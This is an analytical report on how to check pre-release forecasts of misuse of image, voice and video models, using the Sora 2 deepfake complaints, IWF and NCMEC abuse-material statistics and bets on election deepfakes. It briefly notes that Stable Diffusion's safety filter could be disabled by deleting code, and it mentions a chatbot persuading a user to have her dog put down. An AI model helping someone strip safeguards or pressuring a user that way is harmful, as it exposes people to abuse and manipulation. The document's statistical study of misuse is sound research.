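# Forecasting the Misuse of New Generative Media Before Release: Images, Voices and Video

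## What a forecast of misuse is and how it can be checked

Generative AI models produce text, pictures, speech or video in response to a request. The kind of media a model produces is its modality. Before a developer releases a model in a new modality to the public, the developer and outside observers often predict how people will misuse it. A pre-release forecast is a prediction made at this stage about what misuse will follow, how much of it there will be, or how soon it will happen.

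On 30 September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora 2, a model that makes video with synchronised sound. The company's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards, lists "nonconsensual use of likeness" among the new risks. Within three weeks the actor Bryan Cranston had complained that users were copying his face and voice without permission (Combs, 2025, *OpenAI promises stronger protection on Sora 2 after Bryan Cranston complains*). OpenAI had also stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter objected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*).

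OpenAI had named the right harm, but it is less clear that it had predicted the harm well. The card didn't estimate how often the harm would happen or how soon. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* noted that the company already had an opt-in rule for performers, which should have prevented the Cranston videos. A reader could have taken the card as either a warning or an assurance.

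### What counts as misuse

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They acknowledge that calling an outcome "harmful" is a value judgement, and they consider only cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful. For media models, misuse harm is the harm someone causes by deliberately using a model to deceive, abuse, defraud or harass. Much of it involves deepfakes, which are synthetic or AI-altered media that show a real person doing or saying things they never did or said.

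In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann (2025) distinguishes misuse from "harm by design", where the developer of the system intends the harm as much as the user does. One of her examples of harm by design is apps that produce fake nude pictures of real people. Such an app may run on a general image model whose developer never intended this use, so the same case can also be misuse of the model. Hoffmann notes that outsiders usually cannot tell which model is underneath, which makes it hard to check a forecast about one particular model.

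### The steps of a release

A release usually happens in steps, and a forecast has to specify which step it concerns. Staff test the model first. Many developers then bring in outsiders for red teaming, in which people try to make the model produce harmful output to find its weaknesses. Some also let trusted testers, who may be individuals or organisations, use the model before the public can. In a staged release, the developer opens the model to successively larger groups. The public version may be a finished product, such as an app, or a programming interface (API) through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. The developer may also release open weights, which are model files that anyone can download, run and modify. Once these files are released, the developer cannot enforce safeguards on how they are used.

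In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranges these options on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. Her examples show that developers move along it in different ways. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. It first offered DALL·E 2, an image generator, as a hosted product and began moving it to an API seven months later. Stability AI also planned a gradual release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

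Releasing a model gradually gives the developer time to learn. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small, selected group on a hosted model, because the developer can still update or withdraw it and a flaw does less damage while few people can exploit it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) explains that a developer who releases open weights cannot revoke the copies people already hold and, by default, does not see how they are used. Anderljung and Hazell report that anyone with the files for early versions of Stable Diffusion could disable the safety filter by removing a few lines of code. A forecast for Stable Diffusion that assumed hosted access and a working filter would have been out of date in less than two weeks.

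### From capability to harm

A model that can make a convincing deepfake has not yet hurt anyone. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe a causal chain that runs from the development of a capability through its diffusion and use to an initial harm and then a wider impact. For pictures, voices and video it helps to treat safeguards and distribution as links of their own:

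1. The model can produce the material.
2. People who want to do harm have access to it.
3. The safeguards fail to stop them.
4. The result reaches a victim or an audience.
5. Harm follows.

A forecast can fail at any link, including capability. Hoffmann distinguishes whether a model can perform a malicious task at all from how well it performs it, and red teaming mainly tests whether it can. A tester who gets one passable fake voice in forty tries has shown that the model can produce one, but not that a fraudster would find it worth using.

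Access also depends on more than release. *Beyond Release* (2025) divides it into resourcing, usability and utility, which roughly mean whether people can afford to run a model, whether they can use it, and whether it does what they need. Access affects the timing of misuse. Hoffmann dates image generators to about 2017 but links the surge in incidents involving pornographic content to the wider availability of "nudify" apps and pornographic video generators online. A forecaster who watched only capability could have predicted the harm correctly but got the year wrong.

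*Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), a briefing from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards in place. It is therefore always safe to forecast that safeguards will sometimes fail, and doing so hardly counts as a prediction. A useful forecast estimates how often they will fail and how much effort it will take to get round them.

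Distribution depends on things outside the model. Anderljung and Hazell point out that someone who wants to run an influence campaign on social media needs accounts that look authentic, and a platform can cut the campaign short by refusing those accounts. Blackmail with a faked sexual image needs no wider audience, since only the victim has to see it. The last link also differs by harm. In Bernardi and colleagues' election example, the initial harm is that voters come to hold false beliefs, and the wider impact is disenfranchisement or political instability. If a million people watch a fake but none of them believe it, it has not done that initial harm, though it may still have humiliated the person it shows.

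Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 50,000 people each try to defraud someone with a new video model. In each attempt, the chance of a usable clip is 1 in 2, the chance that it gets past the safeguards is 1 in 50, the chance that it reaches its target is 1 in 10, and the chance that the target then pays is 1 in 10. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000, so the forecaster should expect about five successful frauds. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one is above 99%. If the safeguards let through twice as many clips as the forecaster thought, the expected number doubles to ten, but the probability of at least one fraud barely changes. An error at a single link can therefore make a forecast of the number of frauds badly wrong with little effect on the forecast that there will be at least one. Real attempts are not independent, because a person who finds a way round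 a filter tells others, and that makes the total even harder to predict.

### Five things a forecast may state

Forecasts of misuse differ in how far they commit the forecaster. The examples below are invented and concern an imaginary voice model.

| What the forecast states | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | People will use the model to impersonate relatives in phone scams | No such case by an agreed date |
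| Ranking | Phone scams will outnumber political fakes | More political fakes than scams |
| Probability | There is a 70% chance of a documented scam within a year | A poor record over many such statements |
| Size | There will be 200 to 1,000 documented scams in the first year | A count outside the range |
| Timing | The first documented scam will come within two months | A later first case, or none |

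A forecaster can be right that a harm will occur but wrong by a factor of a hundred about its size, which a platform needs to know to decide how many moderators to hire. The forecast also has to describe the kind of harm at some level of detail. The Sora 2 system card covers misuse of likeness and a block on public figures but does not mention the dead, and videos of Martin Luther King Jr. were one of the first cases to cause trouble. Whether the card counts as having forecast that case depends on how finely the scorer divides the harms.

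The card lists four risk areas without ranking them or giving any probability, number or date, which makes it very hard to prove wrong. Any harm on such a list that occurs can be said to have been predicted, and one that hasn't occurred may still do so later. The headings are also broad enough that "deceptive content" covers both a prank and a stolen election. OpenAI also described its safeguards and conceded that some violations might get past them, so the card was compatible with the outcome whether or not a scandal followed.

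### Misses, false alarms and the Brier score

Meteorologists have long faced the same difficulty. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body linked to the World Meteorological Organization, sorts yes-or-no forecasts into hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives. Applied to misuse, a miss is a harm that occurred but that the forecaster did not predict. A false alarm is a harm that the forecaster predicted but that did not occur, or occurred on a much smaller scale. The hit rate is hits divided by the sum of hits and misses, and the false alarm ratio is false alarms divided by the sum of hits and false alarms.

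If a forecast lists 20 harms with a one-year deadline, and five harms occur in that year, all of them on the list, the hit rate is 100% and the false alarm ratio is 75%. The working group warns that a forecaster can raise the hit rate by predicting "yes" more often, so the hit rate should never be used alone. Overall accuracy, the share of all forecasts that came true, cannot be calculated here because it requires a count of correct negatives, and nobody can count the harms that were neither imagined nor committed.

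A warning can be useful despite a high false alarm ratio. The working group accepts that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event may be justified when missing it would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport. A developer who lists 20 harms in order to build 20 filters has a similar justification. But the list is then a checklist, and the developer cannot claim foresight when five of the harms occur.

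Probabilities allow a fairer test. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the usual one: Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N yes-or-no statements, the version now in common use is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability and oᵢ the outcome. It runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 1 for complete certainty that was wrong every time. (Brier's original also counts the gap for the opposite outcome, so his scores run from 0 to 2.)

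Two hypothetical forecasters, Ada and Ben, give probabilities for five events in the year after a video model's release. Ada thinks every danger deserves a strong warning, while Ben tries to distinguish the likely dangers from the unlikely ones.

| Event within the year | Outcome | Ada | Her squared gap | Ben | His squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity complains publicly of a deepfake | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
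| The developer restricts a feature after complaints | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| A single fraud takes more than $1 million | No | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| A court annuls an election because of a fake | No | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| A court convicts a user of harassment | No | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.49** | | **0.068** |

Ada gave both events that happened a higher probability than Ben did, but she still scores far worse than someone who answered 0.5 to everything, who would score 0.25.

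Forecasters also get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Someone who believes 0.3 but states 0.9 for effect worsens their expected score by 0.36.

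The Brier score has two limits when used to check forecasts of misuse. It barely separates a forecaster who says 1 in 100 from one who says 1 in 1,000 unless there are a great many cases, and there have been few releases of new kinds of media. It also counts missing a catastrophe the same as missing a nuisance unless the scorer adds weights.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a tester warns that a voice model will lead to many phone scams, the developer adds strict consent checks, and few scams follow. The forecast looks like a false alarm, but the warning may have prevented the scams. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised Covid-19 example in which any forecast turns out to be wrong once it is published. If the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, the government imposes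 social distancing and there are few infections. Otherwise, the government does nothing and there are many.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting each case separately, with many infections if there is no distancing and few if there is. Both forecasts can be correct because neither depends on how the government reacts. A misuse forecaster can likewise predict, for example, fewer than 50 documented scams if the developer requires proof of consent and more than 1,000 if it does not.

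Only one of the two conditions comes true, however, so only half of the forecast can be tested directly. A rival's model without the consent check offers some evidence about the other half, though its users may differ. Without such evidence, anyone whose prediction failed can claim that their warning prevented the misuse. Records of blocked attempts would help to distinguish prevented misuse from a wrong forecast, since a safeguard that blocked almost no attempts probably did not prevent widespread misuse.

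### Harm that would have happened anyway

The opposite mistake is to credit a forecast with harm that existing tools would have caused anyway. The harm that a release adds beyond this is called marginal harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* sets out six steps for assessing the risk of marginal harm: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society can defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. The paper checks seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and finds six of them incomplete. Those six may still be right, but on their own they do not establish that open models raised the risk.

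The paper applies the steps to non-consensual intimate imagery, sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women before the current image models appeared. The paper still finds a considerable marginal risk from open models, because people can adapt them to produce images of a specific person, and others need little skill to use an adapted model once it is shared.

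Suppose 600 cases of some abuse in the year after a release involve the new model, but in 400 of them the culprit would otherwise have committed the same abuse with an older tool. The marginal harm is then 200 cases. A forecast of 600 cases involving the new model would be exactly right, but a forecast of 600 extra cases would be three times too high. This second forecast is hard to check because no database records which cases would have happened without the release. The marginal harm also depends on the point of comparison. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) compares open models with both closed models and existing technologies, and a release may add much harm relative to one but little relative to the other.

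## How misuse is counted after release

Someone who scores a forecast needs an outcome to set beside it. For misuse, the outcome is usually a count of realized incidents: documented cases in which people used a model's output to cause harm. Nobody sees every case, so the count depends on the recorders as well as on the misuse:

recorded cases = actual cases × share that someone notices × share of those that someone records

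If recorded cases rise tenfold in a year, misuse may have risen tenfold, or it may have doubled while the share recorded rose fivefold. It is impossible to tell which from the count alone. For AI-made media, the main records are collections of press reports and the files of hotlines and police forces, and these sources miss different cases.

### Collections of press reports

Three public databases record AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, which Hoffmann's study drew on; the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC); and the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), people submit cases to the first two and reviewers check them, while the OECD's monitor collects cases automatically and defines an incident more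 broadly.

The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both treat an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it should be sudden. A harm that builds up over months without one triggering event is therefore unlikely to appear in either.

An event also has to become public to be counted. Li and colleagues suspect that the collections contain too many sensational, easily understood events, such as deepfake impersonations. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative AI Misuse* that covert operations may never come to light and that companies may keep attacks private. People blackmailed with faked sexual images have good reason to stay silent, so this abuse could be common but rarely reported in the press.

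### Two studies of reported cases

Marchal and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind, Jigsaw and Google.org, collected misuse that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They used a monitoring tool that gathers posts and articles from millions of sources, and searched news sites and blogs by keyword. Removing duplicates and irrelevant items left 191 cases. They recorded the tactics used in each case and, where the reporting allowed a guess, the main goal. One case could involve several tactics, and the breakdown by goal uses 249 tactic counts, so its percentages are not quite shares of cases, although the paper describes them that way.

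| Main goal | Tactic counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing opinion | 66 | 26.5% |
| Making money from products or services | 51 | 20.5% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% |
| Research and testing | 37 | 14.9% |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% |
| Reaching a larger audience | 9 | 3.6% |
| Child abuse | 3 | 1.2% |
| Other or unclear | 22 | 8.8% |

The research cases are mostly demonstrations of weaknesses in models and should not count as misuse harm. Without them, influencing opinion makes up 31% of the remaining cases and fraud 21%. The study also defines misuse broadly, including low-quality books mass-produced for sale and flattering AI pictures of election candidates. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that some of these uses were neither openly malicious nor against the tools' rules. A forecaster who predicted deception, abuse, fraud and harassment therefore cannot use all 191 cases as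 the outcome.

The choice of categories can also hide how common a harm is. Non-consensual intimate imagery appears 22 times in the breakdown by goal, but only eight of those fall under harassment. Eleven fall under making money, because people sold sexual deepfakes of celebrities or charged for "undressing" photographs.

The size of a case doesn't affect the count either. The study's examples include both a photograph of detained Indian wrestlers that someone altered to make them smile and a large network of fake accounts that defended the United Arab Emirates' presidency of a climate summit.

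Most of the reported misuse took little technical skill. In nearly nine cases out of ten, people used a model's ordinary capabilities rather than attacking the model, and Marchal and colleagues found only two attacks on AI systems outside research. They contrast this with widespread fears of sophisticated, state-sponsored misuse. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the press is least likely to learn of skilled covert operations.

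Other observers do see skilled misuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British hotline that finds sexual imagery of children, real or AI-generated, and works to get it removed. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, many makers of the AI-generated imagery use powerful hardware and complex methods that can take months to master.

Li and colleagues merged two existing collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, or 40%. Many of the others were not misuse. Problematic data collection contributed to 86 incidents and false statements by a model to 56. Text accounted for 219 incidents, images for 93, video for 76 and audio for 49, while 62 involved more than one modality. Malicious use was the most common cause for every modality except text.

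The study sorts harms into 12 categories. Harm to people's autonomy was the most common, and in malicious cases this mostly meant impersonation, such as fraudsters posing as company executives. Malicious cases with political or economic harm mostly involved false stories about politicians, groups of voters or current events. Those with psychological harm mostly involved sexual images made without the subject's knowledge, and those with financial harm mostly involved scams, fraud and extortion.

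Two coding rules affect how forecasts score against these data. The coders recorded at most two harms per incident, choosing the most severe, so the data omit any lesser ones. When a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case. In one incident a chatbot persuaded a user to have her dog put down, and the coders treated the decision as a mistake that had hurt her. Anyone who scored a forecast without allowing for this second rule would count some possible harms as actual ones and find too few false alarms.

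Both studies found a great deal of impersonation, but because both depend on what became public, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would give.

### Hotlines and police

Hotlines record harms that rarely make the news. Marchal and colleagues found nine cases of AI-made child sexual abuse material in 15 months of media reports. In 2023 alone, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 4,700 reports of child exploitation linked to generative AI. The two counts use different units, but nobody could have estimated the number of NCMEC reports from the media count.

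NCMEC is a nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline, and it depends mainly on reports from US companies, which must by law report suspected child sexual abuse material that they become aware of. The IWF's 17 analysts respond to reports from the public and also search for material online themselves. According to IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, it keeps separate figures for reports, web pages, images and videos, because one page may hold hundreds or thousands of images. The IWF counts identical copies of a file once, but it counts an image that differs by a single pixel as a new image, so slight variations of one picture can add up to a large count.

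Police figures are closer to proven offences but may not identify cases that involve AI. In IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), an official of the UK's National Crime Agency puts arrests for online child sexual abuse at nearly 1,000 a month but gives no separate figure for those involving AI. Police files also need checking; in 2025 the IWF assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from a national police database and judged a significant share not to be criminal, often because it could not be certain that the picture showed a child.

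### A rise of 26,362 per cent

In January 2026 the IWF announced a 26,362% rise in realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) gives the counts as 13 videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. By March the IWF had added three videos to the 2025 count, which increased the rise by 23 percentage points to 26,385%.

The percentage is so large largely because the 2024 count was only 13. If analysts had found 26 videos that year, the same 2025 total would have been a rise of 13,131%. A count as small as 13 can also vary widely by chance. If videos were found independently and at random, 13 would be compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 7 to 22 a year. The 2025 total is about 490 times the lower figure and 156 times the higher one. Videos are often found in batches, which widens the range further.

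The IWF's mid-2025 figures show how unstable the ratio is. Its *Major increase in child sexual abuse videos made with AI* (2025) compares 1,300 videos found so far that year with two in the same period of 2024, a ratio of 650. By December analysts had found more than 2,000 further videos, but the ratio for the full year was only about 265.

The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of base. The table combines the IWF's latest figures for 2025 with the 2024 figures from its *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. The figures for still images are the totals minus the videos.

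| Realistic AI material that the IWF recorded | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Reports that contained such material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | 7,063 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Still images only | 7,050 | 4,586 | −35% |

A forecast of an explosion in AI abuse material in 2025 could look right by the number of videos but wrong by the total. The IWF's analysts have the impression that some offenders moved from still images to video after several open video models came out that year, but the hotline does not record this. The IWF also warns that its video total depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The fall in still images could therefore reflect a change in the search as well as in what offenders made.

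The rise in videos is hard to dismiss, because 3,443 would be a large increase over any plausible figure for 2024. The data support a forecast that AI video would become a common form of abuse material, but they do not show by what multiple the number of videos grew.

### From 4,700 reports to 1.5 million, and back to 400,000

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-linked reports for 2023 and 67,000 for 2024, a rise of about 1,325%. The category covers much more than AI-made abuse material, so the rise does not mean that there was fourteen times as much of it. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), the reports can include AI-generated pictures, sexual conversations with chatbots, and photographs of real victims that a company came across while collecting data to train a model.

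The breadth comes partly from the reporting form. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, points out that the form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for very different reasons. NCMEC didn't add an option to mark files as AI-generated until October 2023, so companies had it for about three months of 2023 and all of 2024. That difference alone may explain some of the increase.

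In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. Six months later Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Star, reported that Amazon's reports came from scanning training data for matches with known images of real victims. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, so at least 78% of the reports behind the headline did not involve AI-generated images.

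NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million AI-linked reports for all of 2025, more than 1.1 million of them from Amazon's AI division. Amazon's scanning accounts for about three quarters of the increase over 2024. After human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 of its 1,098,047 training-data reports and withdrew the other 99.6% as false positives that contained no abuse material of any kind.

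NCMEC's web page now gives "more than 400,000" for 2025 and divides the reports as follows.

| What the reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made material | 7,000+ |
| Users who tried to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users who applied an AI tool to an existing abuse file, with no text prompt | 145,000+ |
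| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but unclear what | 200,000+ |

About half of the reports fall in the unclear group. That group has grown since March, when NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) put it at 133,000. The figures for all the other groups have not changed.

Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-made abuse material and that reports of it were few. She was right about the Amazon reports, but the later breakdown makes her wider conclusion doubtful. It contains some 182,000 reports of people who possessed such material, generated it or tried to generate it. NCMEC has not published the same breakdown for 2024, so it is impossible to tell how much of this is new. The totals are also hard to compare, because it is unclear how many of the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division filed in 2024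 are included in that year's 67,000. Reports from everyone else rose elevenfold, from about 36,000 to about 400,000, if all of them are included, and sixfold if none are.

### Faults that recur in these counts

None of these counts comes with the denominator a forecaster needs, either the number of people who use a model or the number of attempts to misuse it. MediaPost, citing Wired, reported that OpenAI sent NCMEC about 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier. More abuse, more users or better detection would each produce such a rise. The IWF does give a total for its own reports. AI material appeared in 491 of the 312,030 reports it confirmed in 2025, or 0.16%, up from 0.07% in 2024. This share measures how much of the abuse material on the internet comes from AI, and is little guide to how often people misuse AI.

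Reporting is uneven. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to the CyberTipline, but only about 300 sent reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total. Companies also differ in how carefully they label what they send. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked about 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. A company that searches thoroughly can look worse than one that barely searches, as happened to Amazon for six months.

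Counts can also change because definitions or reporting duties change. The REPORT Act, a 2024 US law, required platforms to report child sex trafficking. Their reports of it rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC attributes the increase to the law. If a new AI product had come out in 2024, a careless analyst could have attributed the increase to it instead.

Finally, people who record misuse seldom know which tool an offender used, and sometimes cannot tell whether AI was involved. For its 2024 figures, the IWF recorded an image as AI-generated only if the source or the file's metadata suggested it, and said the true number could be higher. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), offenders can often remove the metadata, and analysts sometimes recognise a fake only because they know the real victim. Li and colleagues, like Hoffmann, found it hard to tell which kind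 of model was involved. Where they could identify the tool behind a "nudify" service, it was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion, but these cases may not be typical.

### Forecasts that these records can test

The records are most useful for confirming that a kind of harm has happened. One well-documented case is enough, and it shows that the harm first occurred no later than the date of that case. A lack of recorded cases is much weaker evidence. It counts against a forecast only if someone was looking in the right place and could have recognised the misuse.

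A ranking of two harms by how common they are can be tested if both have a similar chance of entering the same record. The IWF's figures can be used to compare AI video with AI still images, provided that its analysts searched for both. Collections of press reports cannot show whether political fakes outnumber blackmail with faked nudes, because blackmailers avoid publicity and their cases are therefore less likely to reach the press than political fakes, which are made for an audience.

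Forecasts about the misuse of one named model usually can't be checked. Bryan Cranston's complaint about Sora 2 could be used to check one, because the videos came from a known product. Forecasts of marginal harm are even harder to check.

A forecast of the amount of misuse can be tested if it names the record and the unit, for example "the IWF will record between 1,000 and 5,000 realistic AI videos in 2025". That is a forecast of what the IWF will find, and it was correct. The forecast should also say when the figure will be read, because counts can be revised. A forecaster who predicted more than a million AI-linked reports to NCMEC in 2025 would have been right by the March 2026 count but wrong by NCMEC's current count.

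## Dated predictions about political deepfakes

People made more explicit forecasts about political deception than about any other misuse of generated media. Most were warnings without a date, but a few specified a threshold and a deadline, and one was a bet for drinks.

### The 2018 wager

In June 2018 a group of researchers bet on whether a deepfake would cause a scandal in that year's US midterm elections. They included the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and Tim Hwang, who directed the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative at Harvard and MIT. According to *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), the "yes" side would win if, by the end of 2018, a deepfake video about a political candidate received more than two million views before anyone debunked it. The prize was Manhattan cocktails for the "yes" side and tiki drinks for the "no" side.

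These terms are unusually clear but strict. A fake that fact-checkers exposed after one million views would have counted as a "no", however much damage it had already done.

Those who predicted "no" were right. That December, Hwang wrote in Undark (2018) that deepfakes had not appeared in the midterms at all. Metaculus, a website where volunteers give probabilities for future events, had asked almost the same question in *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*, which resolved "No". Its 81 forecasters had put the chance at 20%, giving them a Brier score of 0.04.

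Hwang then made a second bet, that deepfakes would play no significant part in the 2020 elections. His main reason was that propagandists are pragmatic, and deepfakes still took data, computing power and expertise, while a sped-up clip or a false caption served the same purpose with almost none of these. He also expected detection to improve and thought that press coverage of deepfakes would make the public wary. He won this bet too, since the fears voiced before the 2020 election did not come true. Two correct answers are weak evidence of skill, though, because anyone who always bets against a rare event will usually be right.

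Hwang (2020) made a more specific forecast in *Deepfakes*, a May 2020 report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. He expected simple tools such as face-swapping apps to spread widely but to matter less over time, because each popular tool leaves many samples that researchers can use to train detectors. He saw a greater danger in a few tailored fakes by well-resourced campaigns, which might hold them back until a crucial moment.

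The most notorious political fake of the 2024 US campaign, a robocall in Joe Biden's voice, fits neither half of this forecast. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. It found no last-minute deepfake campaign before the November vote. Hwang was right that the damage would be limited, but later explanations for this are based far more on audiences and distribution than on detectors.

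Hwang's forecasts also covered only politics. A reply published by Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, objected that deepfakes had already done serious harm, mostly to women and mostly out of public view. Even correct forecasts about elections could therefore miss the most common harm.

### Warnings without a deadline

In the best-known early warning, *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2018) warned of election manipulation, distorted policy debates, eroded trust in institutions, deeper social divisions, and damage to national security and international relations. They gave no dates or probabilities. Their most original prediction was that once people know convincing fakes exist, a liar can escape blame for something real by calling the evidence fake, which they called the "liar's dividend". This can happen without anyone making a deepfake, so it cannot be detected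 by counting deepfakes.

In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were AI-generated, as Fortune (2024) reported. In Britain, Reform UK's campaign material looked artificial, which led people to accuse the party of fielding candidates who did not exist. The security company Recorded Future (2024) cites this case as evidence that deepfakes erode trust in parties.

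Both cases confirm the wider prediction that people would use the possibility of fakes to cast doubt on real things, but neither shows the liar's dividend, in which someone escapes blame for real misconduct by calling the evidence fake. Trump was playing down a rival's popularity and had no misconduct to explain away, and in the British case the doubt worked against the politicians. To test the narrower claim, researchers would have to compare how voters punish a real scandal when the culprit calls the evidence a deepfake and when he does not.

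Expert rankings are even harder to score. In 2020, Caldwell and colleagues asked a panel to rank crimes that AI could make possible, and it put audio and video impersonation first. That ranking covers fraud as well as politics, so evidence from elections can't confirm or refute it. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and added that AI was amplifying them. Nobody has a common scale for the severity of false news, wars and floods, so that ranking of risks can't be checked.

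Journalists and analysts made more concrete predictions about the 2024 US election. In April, Fortune (2024) pointed out that 44,000 votes in three states had decided the 2020 election, a margin small enough for deepfakes to change the next result. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations warned that fakes released just before election day could have an outsized effect because nobody would have time to debunk them.

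The CFR warning at least included a time frame. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, examined 231 confirmed deepfakes that circulated on social media between May and December 2024 and found that activity rose sharply ahead of key election events, so timing mattered to the people who posted them. No decisive late fake appeared, but this does not disprove the warning, which was only that a late fake "could" have an outsized impact.

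### Probabilities from forecasting sites

Besides the 2018 question, three Metaculus questions on deepfakes and influence campaigns have a stated probability and a known outcome. *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022) asked whether such an attempt would reach the front page of a major news source. *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023) asked whether Meta would report an AI-driven network of fake accounts aimed at the 2024 US presidential election. *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) asked whether a politician in a G20 country would blame a deepfake for a defeat before 2025.

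The site displays the forecasters' last probability, which can make them look wiser than they were. By the final weeks of a question, the news has often settled it. Metaculus also publishes a score averaged over the life of the question. At any moment, this score is

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the forecasters gave to what actually happened. A constant 50% scores zero. Working backwards from the published score gives the constant forecast that would have done equally well.

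| Question | Outcome | Last probability | Squared gap | Equivalent constant forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of a US candidate passes 2 million views, 2018 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 23% | 0.05 |
| Damaging deepfake on a major front page, 2023 | Yes | 75% | 0.06 | 62% | 0.15 |
| Meta reports an AI-driven network, 2024 | No | 66% | 0.44 | 72% | 0.52 |
| G20 politician blames a deepfake for a defeat | No | 1% | 0.00 | 65% | 0.42 |
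| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.13** | | **0.28** |

The forecasters' final probabilities scored much better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, but their average score over the whole life of the questions was slightly worse than that. The G20 question accounts for most of the difference. Their final forecast of 1% scored very well, but their poor average score on the question means that they had at some point thought the event likely. A constant forecast of 65% would have given the same average, but so would a shorter period of near-certainty. Four questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, though both of the large errors were false alarms about elections.

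A forecaster could correctly predict the misuse and still get the Meta question wrong. An Iranian group used ChatGPT to write divisive material about the 2024 election, but that didn't count because the question required a report by Meta.

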